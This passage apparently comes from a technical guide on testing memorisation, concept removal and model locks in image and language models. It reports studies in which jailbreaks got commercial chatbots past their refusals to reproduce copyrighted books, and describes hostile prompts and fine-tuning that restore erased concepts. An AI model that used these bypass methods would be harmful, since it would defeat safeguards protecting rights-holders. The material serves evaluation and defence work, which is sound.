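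Pooling the items gives a smaller upper limit, but only on the average chance of a copy. Wanda's 112 images, with ten clean generations each, make 1,120 generations in total, which puts that average below about 0.3% on the original prompts. The model could still copy one of the images 10% of the time. An artist cares about the risk to their own painting, so the studio should give a limit for each one.

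The studio allowed its attacker one GPU for a day. At two seconds per picture, that is 43,200 pictures, or 216 for each of the 200 paintings. If none of the 216 pictures copies a given painting, the studio can be 95% confident that the model's copying rate for that painting is below 1.4%. But if the model copied every painting at exactly that rate, about ten of the 200 would still show no copies by chance. To be 95% confident about all 200 limits at once, the studio has to raise the limit to 3.8%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 pictures for a single painting and 600,000 for all 200, or two weeks on that GPU, even without correcting for testing 200 paintings at once.

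Even a small chance of copying matters because users can try again. If each try has probability $p$ of producing a copy, the chance of at least one copy in $N$ independent tries is $1 - (1-p)^N$. A 0.1% chance per try becomes 63% over 1,000 tries. One person may never make that many attempts at a single painting, but the users of a popular model might together do so within a day.

Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023), in *VA3*, turned this arithmetic against a class of protections that promised a mathematical limit on copying. The protection they attacked, CP-k, compares the model with a "safe" model that has never seen the protected image. It rejects a picture if the first model is much more likely than the second to produce it. For a threshold $k$, the chance $p_k$ of a copy in an accepted picture satisfies

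$$p_k \le \frac{2^k}{\nu_k}\, q$$

where $q$ is the safe model's chance of producing such a picture by coincidence and $\nu_k$ is the share of pictures that the filter accepts. With invented numbers, let $q$ be one in a million, $k = 10$ and $\nu_k = 0.5$. The limit is then about 0.2% per picture. The guarantee is sound, but it allows a copy with a probability of up to 87% over 1,000 pictures.

Li and colleagues proved that if every try has at least some fixed chance $\sigma$ of success, an attacker succeeds with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ after more than $\log_{1-\sigma}\varepsilon$ tries. With $\sigma$ at 1%, about 459 tries give a 99% chance. The theorem would not apply to a filter that rejected every copy, because $\sigma$ would be zero. In their example, repeated requests with an ordinary prompt had limited success against CP-k, but almost all the pictures were copies when they used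 a prompt optimised with the weights of both models. Anyone can reuse such a prompt without the weights.

*Beyond Memorization* (Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, 2025) gives a more general version. It assumes that protected images make up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution, and that the model's output distribution differs from the training distribution by at most $\delta$. Each random sample is then a protected image with probability at least $\alpha - \delta$, so if $\alpha$ is larger than $\delta$, a copy becomes almost certain over enough samples. If $\alpha$ is 0.1% and $\delta$ is 0.05%, 1,000 samples give at least a 39% chance of a copy. For a single painting among a billion pictures, however, $\alpha$ is a billionth, and any real model's $\delta$ is likely to be larger, so the bound guarantees nothing. The result is therefore mainly a warning about whole categories of protected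 material.

These limits apply only to the prompts in the test. A model that generates 3,000 images from a painting's title without copying the painting may still copy it when given a prompt that describes the painting or an embedding found by search. An operator that runs its model behind a website can also cap requests per user, which limits $N$. The studio cannot do that once people have downloaded the weights.

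### Extraction from language models

Testing a language model follows the same steps, except that a tester with access to the token probabilities can often calculate the chance of a copy directly. The common test takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. The tester usually makes the model choose the most probable token at every step, which produces a single answer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* how this can miss a copy. When Llama 1 13B continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby* this way, its answer differed slightly from the book, but under ordinary sampling it would write the exact text 14.3% of the time.

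That figure requires no sampling. The chance of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token $z_t$ after the ones before it:

$$p_z = \prod_{t} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the ones before it. Running the passage through the model once gives all of these probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces the passage 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so only 0.5% of the time, and a tester who sampled ten answers would miss it about 95% of the time.

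Near-copies are harder to test for than exact copies because there are so many of them. Allowing just two changed tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion variants for a vocabulary of 32,000. A tester can sample instead, but needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs 1% of the time. Cooper and colleagues estimate that measuring a rate of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 samples per passage, far more than the 3,000 clean generations that rule out a rate above 0.1%, because a reliable measurement requires many hits. Their method follows the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original, which gives a lower bound on the true risk. It takes about as much compute as 20 samples. Of the Wikipedia passages tested on OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% had at least a 0.1% chance of being reproduced exactly, and 2.57% had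 at least that chance when near-copies were included.

Commercial systems do not normally show these probabilities, and they add safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025 with the access of an ordinary paying customer. They supplied only a short opening passage from each book and measured how much of the rest came back, in order and nearly word for word. To exclude coincidences, they counted only passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

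| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes, after 258 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, after 5,179 attempts |

A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's refusals. Even after it was jailbroken, GPT-4.1 refused to go beyond the first chapter. The result again depends heavily on how many attempts the tester makes, since a tester who stopped at 100 would have reported that both Claude and GPT-4.1 were safe.

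These numbers are not typical of all books. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised heavily, and for most of the eleven copyrighted books they recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model and reported the best run, so the table can't be used to rank the four systems by risk. It does show that the safeguards on three of the four systems failed to prevent long copies of at least one book.

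The minimum length of a match is now disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, after being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full text, could reproduce as much as 60% of books left out of the fine-tuning. The researchers tested 81 copyrighted books and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book, across 100 generations for each excerpt.

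Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. Cooper also co-wrote the two studies just described, which use stricter measures. A match must usually be at least 50 tokens long (about 37 words) to count, because shorter matches can be coincidences. Pooling 100 generations makes coincidences more frequent, just as it does for copies. If a particular five-word phrase turns up by chance in 1% of generations, it has a 63% probability of turning up at least once in 100 generations, and the measure will then count it as memorised.

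Cooper's second objection is that the prompts may leak the answer. Each prompt summarised the excerpt, including its names, events and order, and a capable model could rebuild short phrases from that summary. The researchers removed matches that repeated five words in a row from the prompt, but a model can assemble a phrase from words scattered across the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure counted between 20% and 51% of the book as memorised, although no single answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

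Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, as Cooper suggests, would settle much of this disagreement, because the models can't have memorised those books. As their control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories rather than real books, and GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They took this as a sign that the task alone produces almost no extraction, but in Cooper's view the same score in the main experiment would have meant that the model had memorised a fifth of the book.

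Cooper objects to the study's percentages, but accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and considers it plausible that it could bring out a great deal. Some answers in the study matched a book for hundreds of consecutive words, which neither chance nor a summary can explain. The objection matters in practice because people preparing copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about using the study as evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) addresses the same problem by formalising when generated text is valid evidence that a model memorised its source, partly to help courts assess expert testimony.

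## Testing whether a concept has been removed

The studio's second claim is about one painter's style. The copying test can't settle it, because a model could imitate her style in a picture of a harbour she never painted and still score near zero for similarity to her work. Conversely, methods for removing a concept often leave individual training images recoverable. The tester has to define the style, prompt for it in many ways, detect it in the results, and then check what else the removal damaged and whether the style comes back.

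### Where the concept ends

Researchers have no standard definition of a concept. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. It leaves out everyday objects because hardly anyone would ask a developer to remove something as general as cars.

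The harder part is deciding which other concepts the model should still be able to draw. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses photographs of 20 kinds of object, each redrawn by a commercial service in 60 styles, so every picture has one style label and one object label. If a developer removes one style, the neighbours to keep are the other 59. Moon and colleagues instead picked, for each concept, the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to it, which include neighbours that a person might not think to list. The unmodified model drew a recognisable banana in 80% of attempts, but in only 20% after ESD had removed Pikachu, a cartoon character that is also yellow.

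Removing a narrow concept without damaging related ones is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested removing combinations such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, which should leave the model able to produce dogs in other styles and other subjects in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the combination in 91% of pictures, but the model then got other objects in the same style right only 5% of the time, and the same object in other styles 15% of the time. They suggest that ESD can't define the limits of a concept well because it works from a single prompt.

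Whether a removal counts as a success is sometimes a matter of opinion. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a method for removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person on benchmark prompts, while hostile prompts more often produced a clothed person. A nudity detector counts both results as successes, but a user who asked for a portrait would accept only the clothed person.

The painter gains from a broad definition of her style and the studio from a narrow one, so neither should set it alone. She and an outside curator could separately sort the same 100 pictures, some by her and some by painters with similar work, according to whether they show her style. If they disagree on 15, no detector can settle those cases, and the studio should exclude them from its claim of removal before it sees any results.

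### Prompts and detectors

A user can request a painter's style by naming her, paraphrasing her name or describing the look without mentioning her. Moon and colleagues report that ESD and UCE were originally tested with one prompt per concept. They used 16,000. A language model listed attributes of each concept and wrote 10,000 English prompts that combined them. They then had 1,000 of these translated into each of five other languages and added 1,000 hostile prompts. After Concept Ablation had removed a celebrity, the model still drew that person in 2% of pictures from English prompts and 13% of pictures from translated ones.

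A removal test needs a control, in which the unmodified model is given the same prompts. Many researchers test the removal of unsafe content with I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce it without explicitly asking for it. Moon and colleagues found that the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe content for only 34% of the I2P prompts, compared with 65% of their own prompts. A method that lowers the I2P rate to 17% has halved it, although the result could be misread as an 83% success rate.

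When the concept is a style, the detector is the weakest part of the test. Moon and colleagues show a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) three pictures of the concept made by the unmodified model, then prompt it to reason step by step about whether a new picture contains the concept. On labelled test sets, this method was right 83% of the time for characters and 82.5% for styles. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on real paintings identified the style of 85% of real test paintings but only 57% of the pictures that one diffusion model made in the same styles. They reached 98% on their own dataset, but its styles come from a photo service's filters, which are far more uniform than any painter's work, so a tester shouldn't expect 98% on a real artist.

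### Correcting for the detector's errors

An overall accuracy hides two different errors, and the tester needs each one separately. Let $c$ be the share of true cases that the detector catches, $a$ the share of clean pictures that it wrongly flags, and $f$ the share of all pictures that it flags. If the true rate is $r$, then $f = c\,r + a\,(1-r)$, and so

$$r = \frac{f - a}{c - a}$$

Suppose the studio's detector flags 4% of the pictures from the altered model, catches 80% of the pictures that contain the concept, and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. The true rate is (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 pictures, the detector flags 40, and about half of those flags are mistakes.

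The correction can change how two methods compare. If a second method has 3% of its pictures flagged, its corrected rate is 1.3%. The first method then leaves twice as much of the style behind as the second, although its raw rate is only a third higher.

Correcting for the detector's errors also widens the uncertainty. With 1,000 pictures, sampling error alone puts the flagged share between 2.8% and 5.2%, and the true rate between about 1.0% and 4.1%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. If the studio estimated it from 300 clean pictures and the detector flagged six of them, the real rate could be between 0.7% and 4.3%. If it is 4% or higher, all 40 flags could be false alarms and the style could be gone completely. Checking more clean pictures by hand would therefore help the studio more than generating more pictures to test.

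The classifier's errors have to be measured on pictures from the altered model, because removal changes what the model draws. Zhang and colleagues found that after ESD removed an object, the pictures often had no identifiable object and looked like waves or foliage, so the classifier labelled them "sea" or "trees". When the object to remove was the sea, ESD got a poor score, possibly only because of this mislabelling.

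### What else the model lost

Zhang and colleagues use three accuracies. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures, from prompts for the removed concept, that the classifier does not assign to it. In-domain retain accuracy is how often the classifier recognises the other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining styles. Cross-domain retain accuracy does the same for the other kind, such as objects after the removal of a style. These are their results for five of the nine methods they tested, on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they had fine-tuned on their pictures:

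| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| EDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% |

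ESD and UCE remove a style equally well, but UCE also leaves the model unable to generate half of its objects. The first column alone does not show this difference. The studio allowed a drop of at most three points in recognising other styles, and ESD would probably exceed that limit here even though it removes the style almost every time.

A removal method also has to handle more than one request, since a second painter may write to the studio next month. When Zhang and colleagues removed six styles one after another, some of the earlier ones began to return. With UCE, the average of the two retain accuracies fell from 81% to 29% at the second request.

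To measure general loss of quality, Moon and colleagues compute FID from 30,000 captions unrelated to the removed concept. They also check whether the model still generates the rest of a prompt that names the concept. For example, if Pikachu has been removed, a prompt for Pikachu on a red sofa beside a lamp should still produce the sofa and the lamp.

### Rankings that change with the metric

Moon and colleagues scored seven methods on nine criteria and averaged the ranks. The table gives four of the criteria, averaged over the four kinds of concept. The third column is the share of pictures of the concept's 100 neighbours that the model drew correctly.

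| Method | Pictures still showing the concept | Neighbours drawn correctly | FID | Concept shown under hostile prompts | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 13.2 | 49.1% | – |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 13.8 | 25.2% | 2.8 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 15.2 | 10.7% | 3.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 50.2% | 16.6 | 19.6% | 3.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 14.2 | 28.0% | 3.7 |
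| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 14.5 | 14.8% | 4.0 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 15.3 | 12.5% | 4.9 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 32.6 | 16.6% | 5.7 |

UCE has the best average rank of the seven methods but ranks sixth at removing the concept. Receler ranks first at removal and last at drawing the rest of the prompt. Moon and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything. The average rank also doesn't show which method would protect a painter, because it rewards leaving the model unchanged. If the unmodified model were ranked with the seven methods, it would come first for FID, preserving neighbouring concepts, speed and the look of its images, and last on every measure of removal. Its average rank would be 3.9, the second best of the eight.

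The results also vary by type of concept. UCE left celebrities in 0.1% of pictures and characters in 3.4%, but styles in 36% and unsafe content in 60%, so its overall rate of 25% is a poor estimate for any one type.

The later *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) is a software library that tries to put all methods through the same test. It runs twelve removal techniques, in their September 2026 versions, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or, in one case, a close variant. Of its nine metrics, one counts how often the removed concept appears in images generated from I2P prompts, and three count it under different adversarial prompt attacks. Another three measure image quality and match to the prompt, and the last two combine removal with retention. The public results cover only one concept, nudity. eval-learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* ranks the techniques by the average of two scores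 that combine safety and quality, one giving safety 60% of the weight and the other 40%.

| Place | Technique | I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell attack | MMA-Diffusion attack | FID | CLIP score | 60% safety | 40% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SSD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 158 | 25.5 | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| 2 | MACE | 4% | 0% | 8% | 133 | 26.4 | 0.796 | 0.812 |
| 4 | UCE | 6% | 10% | 8% | 130 | 27.2 | 0.738 | 0.781 |
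| 9 | ESD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 242 | 21.4 | 0.647 | 0.543 |
| 11 | TraSCE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 231 | 16.7 | 0.576 | 0.400 |
| 12 | Concept Steerers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 237 | 15.6 | 0.488 | 0.357 |

The only three techniques with no failures rank ninth, eleventh and twelfth. SSD and MACE swap first place when the weight on safety drops from 60% to 40%.

The FIDs on the leaderboard should be read with caution. According to eval-learn's documentation page, *FID*, an unmodified model scores between 10 and 30, and anything above 50 indicates serious damage. Every technique on the leaderboard is above 125. Moon and colleagues measured 15.7 for ESD on unsafe content, while the leaderboard has 242. According to the same page, FID also means little with 50 pictures or fewer. The leaderboard may well rest on runs of that size, because the I2P scores are all multiples of 2% and the Ring-A-Bell scores are all multiples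 of 10%, which would fit 50 and 10 pictures. As in the copying test, if a technique has no failures in ten tries, its true failure rate could still be 26%. The CLIP scores do suggest that TraSCE and Concept Steerers damaged the model badly, because theirs are about ten points below those of the leading techniques.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) proposes combining attack success and FID in a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both scores are high. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. An unmodified model would score near the bottom, as it should. The ranking still depends on how FID is converted to a number between 0 and 1.

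### Hostile prompts

An attacker can search for prompts that make the altered model produce the concept. When Zhang and colleagues attacked each altered model this way, the unlearning accuracy of all nine methods fell below 60%, and UCE's dropped from over 90% to under 50%.

The figures of Moon and colleagues look much better, but their attack, Ring-A-Bell, was weaker. It optimises prompts to resemble the concept in CLIP's representation, without adapting them to the model under test. In their style tests, the unmodified model showed the style in 64% of pictures from ordinary prompts but only 34% from the attack's prompts. For ESD, the shares were 9.8% and 4.7%. Resisting an attack that works less well than ordinary prompts is little evidence of robustness, so a tester should always run the attack on the unmodified model first.

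*Concept Acupuncturist* reports that prompts crafted against one diffusion model transfer poorly to others. In its tests, ESD and UCE were clearly the weaker methods, and ConceptPrune, which sets the neurons linked to the concept to zero, was the most robust.

Methods that resist attacks better tend to do more damage to unrelated images. According to *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), some methods that train against the concept resist attacks well but substantially degrade unrelated images, while methods that edit the weights directly are faster but often unreliable under attack. *AEGIS* (2026) describes the same trade-off, and *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found it in a single pair of methods, where the slightly more robust one did worse on general concepts. All three papers propose methods meant to avoid the trade-off,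 so emphasizing it strengthens the case for those methods.

Prompts are also only one way to recover a removed concept. Weng and colleagues brought most concepts back with attacks that had access to the weights. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites tests in which the altered model has to fill in or finish part of a picture, and many models that passed ordinary tests still had traces of the concept.

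### Fine-tuning afterwards

People who download a model usually adapt it to their own purposes, without trying to restore what the developer removed. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how such adaptation affects removed concepts. They removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on random pictures of the same general kind as the removed concepts, but not of the concepts themselves. In the celebrity test, for example, they removed 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on others. The table shows how often four of the models produced the removed content before and after fine-tuning.

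| Method | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after | Unsafe content before | Unsafe content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

UCE was almost unaffected, though it had removed little unsafe content to begin with. Some users could encounter a removed concept without asking for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model sometimes drew a car, a concept they had removed, when the prompt asked for an airplane.

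They explain the return with a proof in a simplified linear model. Removal moves the weights in certain directions. If training on new pictures pushes the weights even partly back along those directions, some of the concept returns, however unrelated the pictures look. The proof covers only the simplified model, but it fits the different results for ESD's two versions in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026). ESD-u changes the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning changes. After ESD-u removed golf balls, fine-tuning on only 50 pictures brought them back. Van Gogh's style also came back after ESD-u, though later, but it didn't come back after ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers.

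Aladawi and colleagues also propose a six-minute repair in which the developer trains the model a little further while limiting the directions in which the weights can move. With this repair, Van Gogh's style no longer returned after removal with ESD-u. But their test counts a return only if a classifier recognises the concept in at least 30% of pictures, and the highest share after the repair was 28.6%. The published percentages are consistent with about 21 pictures per measurement, in which case one more picture would have changed the result. The repair delayed the return of golf balls after ESD-u and made no difference after ESD-x. It could not help where UCE had failed to remove golf balls, so the tester should check the initial removal before testing whether it lasts.

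Deliberately restoring a concept is faster still. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) trained small add-on modules on pictures in Van Gogh's style for 100 steps, with one picture per step. Before this training, detectors found no trace of the style in 99% of pictures from a model altered by CeFlune. That share fell to 6.5% after 50 steps and zero after 100. For ESD, UCE and two other methods, it ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. It stayed highest for AdvUnlearn, which trains against hostile prompts, falling from 92% to 72.5%.

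These figures can't show how much of the style was left in the model, because fine-tuning on pictures of a style can also teach it to a model that never had it. The studio needs a second control, a comparable model that never learned the painter's style, fine-tuned on the same 20 pictures. Suppose the altered model then imitates her in 70% of pictures. If the control does so in 65%, the removal left almost nothing an attacker could use. If the control does so in only 15%, the altered model still had most of the style.

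### Language models and the retrained reference

Researchers on language models can often afford a better control, which is to train the model again without the data. They usually work with small models or add the data themselves in a fine-tuning step, so that leaving it out is cheap. *MUSE* (2024) uses such a retrained model as the reference in a benchmark built on news articles and books. It separates properties that a single removal score would mix together:

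- Verbatim recall: how far the model's continuation of a removed passage overlaps with the real one.
- Knowledge: the model answers questions about the content of the removed text.
- Privacy leakage: a statistical test tries to tell whether the model ever trained on the text.
- Utility: the model answers questions about the text it was supposed to keep.

The benchmark also covers how well a method copes with larger amounts of text and with repeated requests.

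The privacy measure compares how well a test separates the removed texts from similar texts that the model never saw. The AUC is 0.5 if the test only guesses and lies near 0 or 1 if it separates them almost perfectly. The score is

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

usually given as a percentage, and zero is best. A method can miss in either direction. If the removed text is still too familiar to the model, the test recognises it. If the method has pushed the model too hard, the text becomes abnormally improbable, more so than a text the model has never seen, and the test recognises it again. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.8 for its own method on the news articles and values above 100 for two older ones, NPO and Grad-Diff. With a retrained AUC of about 0.5, a value near 100 means almost perfect detection. *EvoMU*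 (2026) warns that the underlying test can vary a lot with the sample of texts, so small differences mean little.

Comparison with the reference model can also show that the lowest score is not the best one. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and measured how much each model's answers overlapped with the original answers about the authors it should forget.

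| Model (Llama 2 7B) | Overlap with the removed answers | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.000004 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.408 | 1.0 |
| Output filter | 0.000 | 0.0002 |
| GUARD | 0.391 | 0.165 |

Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model with the retrained one, so a low value means that the two clearly differ. The retrained model's output still overlaps with the correct answers by 0.408, because any fluent answer to a question shares words with the correct one. The output filter looks perfect in the first column, but its forget quality is close to that of the original model. GUARD comes much closer to the retrained model, but it doesn't change the weights. It recognises questions about the forgotten authors and blocks the forbidden words as the model writes, so anyone with a copy of the model can skip it, as with IRECE.

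Researchers have also begun to test the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) calls a metric faithful if it separates models that learned the data from models that didn't, and robust if its result survives harmless changes, such as storing the weights less precisely. The robustness test also includes training the model on the removed data again and comparing how fast it learns with how fast a model that never saw the data does. The studio needs the same control for its 20 pictures. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended this testing to 20 metrics, using 30 small models trained with the data and 30 without. Its own metric, which looks for remaining knowledge inside the network by transferring internal signals between models, ranked first. For models that handle pictures as well as text, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) found that the most faithful of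 13 metrics was among the less robust, and that two of the robust ones separated the models poorly. Researchers therefore haven't settled which metric to use, even for test models where they know which ones learned the data.

### Suppression or removal

Researchers disagree about whether it is enough for a model to stop producing the concept. *Erased or Dormant* (2025) argues that it is not, because light fine-tuning restored high-quality images of objects that ESD and UCE had removed. The paper concludes that such methods often change only surface behaviour and leave the model able to draw the object. Zhang and colleagues interpret the return of previously removed styles after later requests in the same way.

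Feng and colleagues instead define the goal for generative models as not reproducing the target, whatever influence the data had. They also reject the retrained model as a gold standard because retraining a large model costs too much, two runs on the same data produce different weights, and the remaining data may resemble the removed data so closely that a retrained model produces similar things anyway. The last objection is the strongest, as the Mickey Mouse example from CommonCanvas showed. The first two are weaker for small models, where researchers can train several reference models and measure how much they differ.

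According to the paper reporting the fine-tuning experiment on Van Gogh's style, quick restoration may be useful if the reasons for a removal change, for example if the painter later sells the studio a licence. But she would probably not want everyone who downloads the model to be able to restore her style that quickly.

The two sides are mostly defending different promises, and each promise needs its own evidence:

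| Promise to the painter | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "Our website does not produce your style." | The rate on ordinary and hostile prompts, corrected for the detector's errors, with the website's safeguards running |
| "Nobody can bring your style back with 20 of your pictures and a day on one GPU." | The same fine-tuning on the altered model and on a model that never learned the style |
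| "The model keeps nothing it learned from your pictures." | A comparison with models trained without them |

Suppression, through a method such as GUARD or a filter, is enough for the first promise, but the studio can't make that promise because it publishes the weights. The studio's claim makes the second promise, which can be tested in two days on one GPU, with one day for the altered model and one for the control. The painter should ask for both results. The third promise would require the studio to train its generator again at close to the original cost, and it could then simply publish the new model.

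## Testing whether a lock keeps a stolen model useless

The studio's third claim is that a copy is useless to anyone who runs it without buying the key. The studio publishes the weights, so a thief has everything except the key. Fine-tuning can undo a lock, just as it can bring back a painter's style. Whether the copy is useless then depends on the thief's alternatives, since nobody gains from stealing a model that draws worse than a free one or costs more to repair than to replace.

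### How a lock ties good pictures to a key

A lock gives a model two behaviours and a secret that switches between them. In ModelLock, the secret is a way of editing pictures, made up of an editing model, a text prompt and the editing settings. Gao and colleagues state that nobody can unlock the model without all three. In FMLock, which Liu, Jia and Gong introduced in 2024, the key is one fixed pattern of random noise added to the training pictures. PCDiff feeds its 128-bit key into extra layers in the decoder.

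*GoodDiffusion* locks models that turn one picture into another, for example a blurred photograph into a sharp one. The owner keeps a second network that computes a faint signature for each input picture. About half of the training examples pair an input that carries its signature with the proper result, and the rest pair an unsigned input with a fixed warning image. The finished model sharpens signed photographs and returns the warning image for all others.

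| Lock | What it locks | Key | Unprotected model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelLock | Picture classifiers | Editing prompt | 93.9% accuracy | 92.3% | 5.7% |
| PCDiff | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 128 bits | Serves as the reference | FID 8.5 to 11.3 | FID 35 to 64 |
| GoodDiffusion | A model that enlarges small photographs of faces | A signature for each picture | FID 22.1 | FID 28.3 | FID 378.8 |
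| GoodDiffusion, early test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | A secret text in the prompt | FID 51.0 | FID 50.6 | FID 284.3 |

The locks can't be ranked from these rows, because each paper used its own reference pictures. Gai and colleagues also computed PCDiff's scores from 500 pictures, whereas Moon and colleagues used 30,000 captions for their FIDs.

ModelLock protects some models less well than its average suggests. One pet-image classifier, locked with the prompt "with baseball in the background", was still 48.5% accurate without the key. On chest X-rays, the lock lowered one model's AUC from 0.840 to 0.702, where 0.5 is guessing, so a thief would still have a partly working diagnostic tool.

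Several locked classifiers scored 0.00% on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. They scored this low because they had learned to assign unedited pictures to an extra, meaningless class. These scores measure how the classifiers respond to unedited pictures, but not whether their weights still hold the ability to tell a cat from a truck.

### What the thief could use instead

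To test a lock, the studio needs to generate pictures from the same prompts with the unprotected original, the locked model with the key, the locked model without it, and the best free model, then score each set against the same reference pictures. Suppose the FIDs are 14.5, 15, 120 and 30, respectively. The lock worsens the FID for paying customers by half a point, which is within the one point that the studio allowed. A thief without the key gets an FID of 120, far worse than the free model's 30, so the stolen copy is useless as it stands.

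Comparison with the free model also shows that the studio set its threshold in the wrong place. It counted the lock as broken if the FID without the key came within 10 points of the FID with it, which here means 25 or lower. If a thief got the copy to 28, the lock would not count as broken, yet the thief would have a better model than any available for free. If the best free model scored 18, the rule would be too strict, since a copy at 22 would count as a break even though a better model was free. The studio should count the lock as broken when the copy beats the best free model. It also has to name that model and the date of the comparison, because developers keep releasing better ones, and test with the kind of prompts its customers pay for.

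Published locks often raise customers' FID by more than half a point. With *GoodDiffusion*, the FID for enlarging pictures of faces rose from 22.1 to 28.3 on one type of model and from 13.4 to 28.6 on another. The loss in quality depends on how strongly the signature marks the input. When the signature made up 1% of the signed picture, the model accepted 15.9% of unsigned pictures and refused 8.4% of signed ones. At 10%, it accepted no unsigned pictures and refused 0.25% of signed ones. At 50%, it still accepted no unsigned pictures, but customers' FID rose to 37.2. The tester therefore has to use the same signature strength for the whole test.

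FID describes a whole set of pictures, so the tester should also count individual successes. *GoodDiffusion* does this with the abuse rate, the share of requests without a signature that still produce a good picture. The rate was zero or close to it for the image-to-image models, but 3.3% in the early test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At that rate, a thief who generated 1,000 pictures would get about 33 good ones.

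### Why the FID gap misleads

Shi and colleagues list the FID gap, which they take from the FMLock paper, as a measure of whether a lock works:

$$\text{FID gap} = \text{FID}_{\text{without key}} - \text{FID}_{\text{with key}}$$

A hypothetical Lock A gives an FID of 15 with the key and 60 without it, a gap of 45. Lock B gives 30 and 120, a gap of 90. Lock B has the larger gap, but its paying customers get twice the FID they would get with Lock A. If a free model scores 30, Lock B adds no protection in return, because a thief already has no use for images at 60.

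The gap can also grow because the pictures made without the key become absurd. GoodDiffusion reaches an FID of 378.8 because the locked model always returns the same warning image, and a set of identical pictures gets about the worst FID possible when compared with varied photographs. PCDiff's distorted pictures score 35 to 64 and may still be good enough for some thieves, but once the pictures are unusable, a higher score adds no protection.

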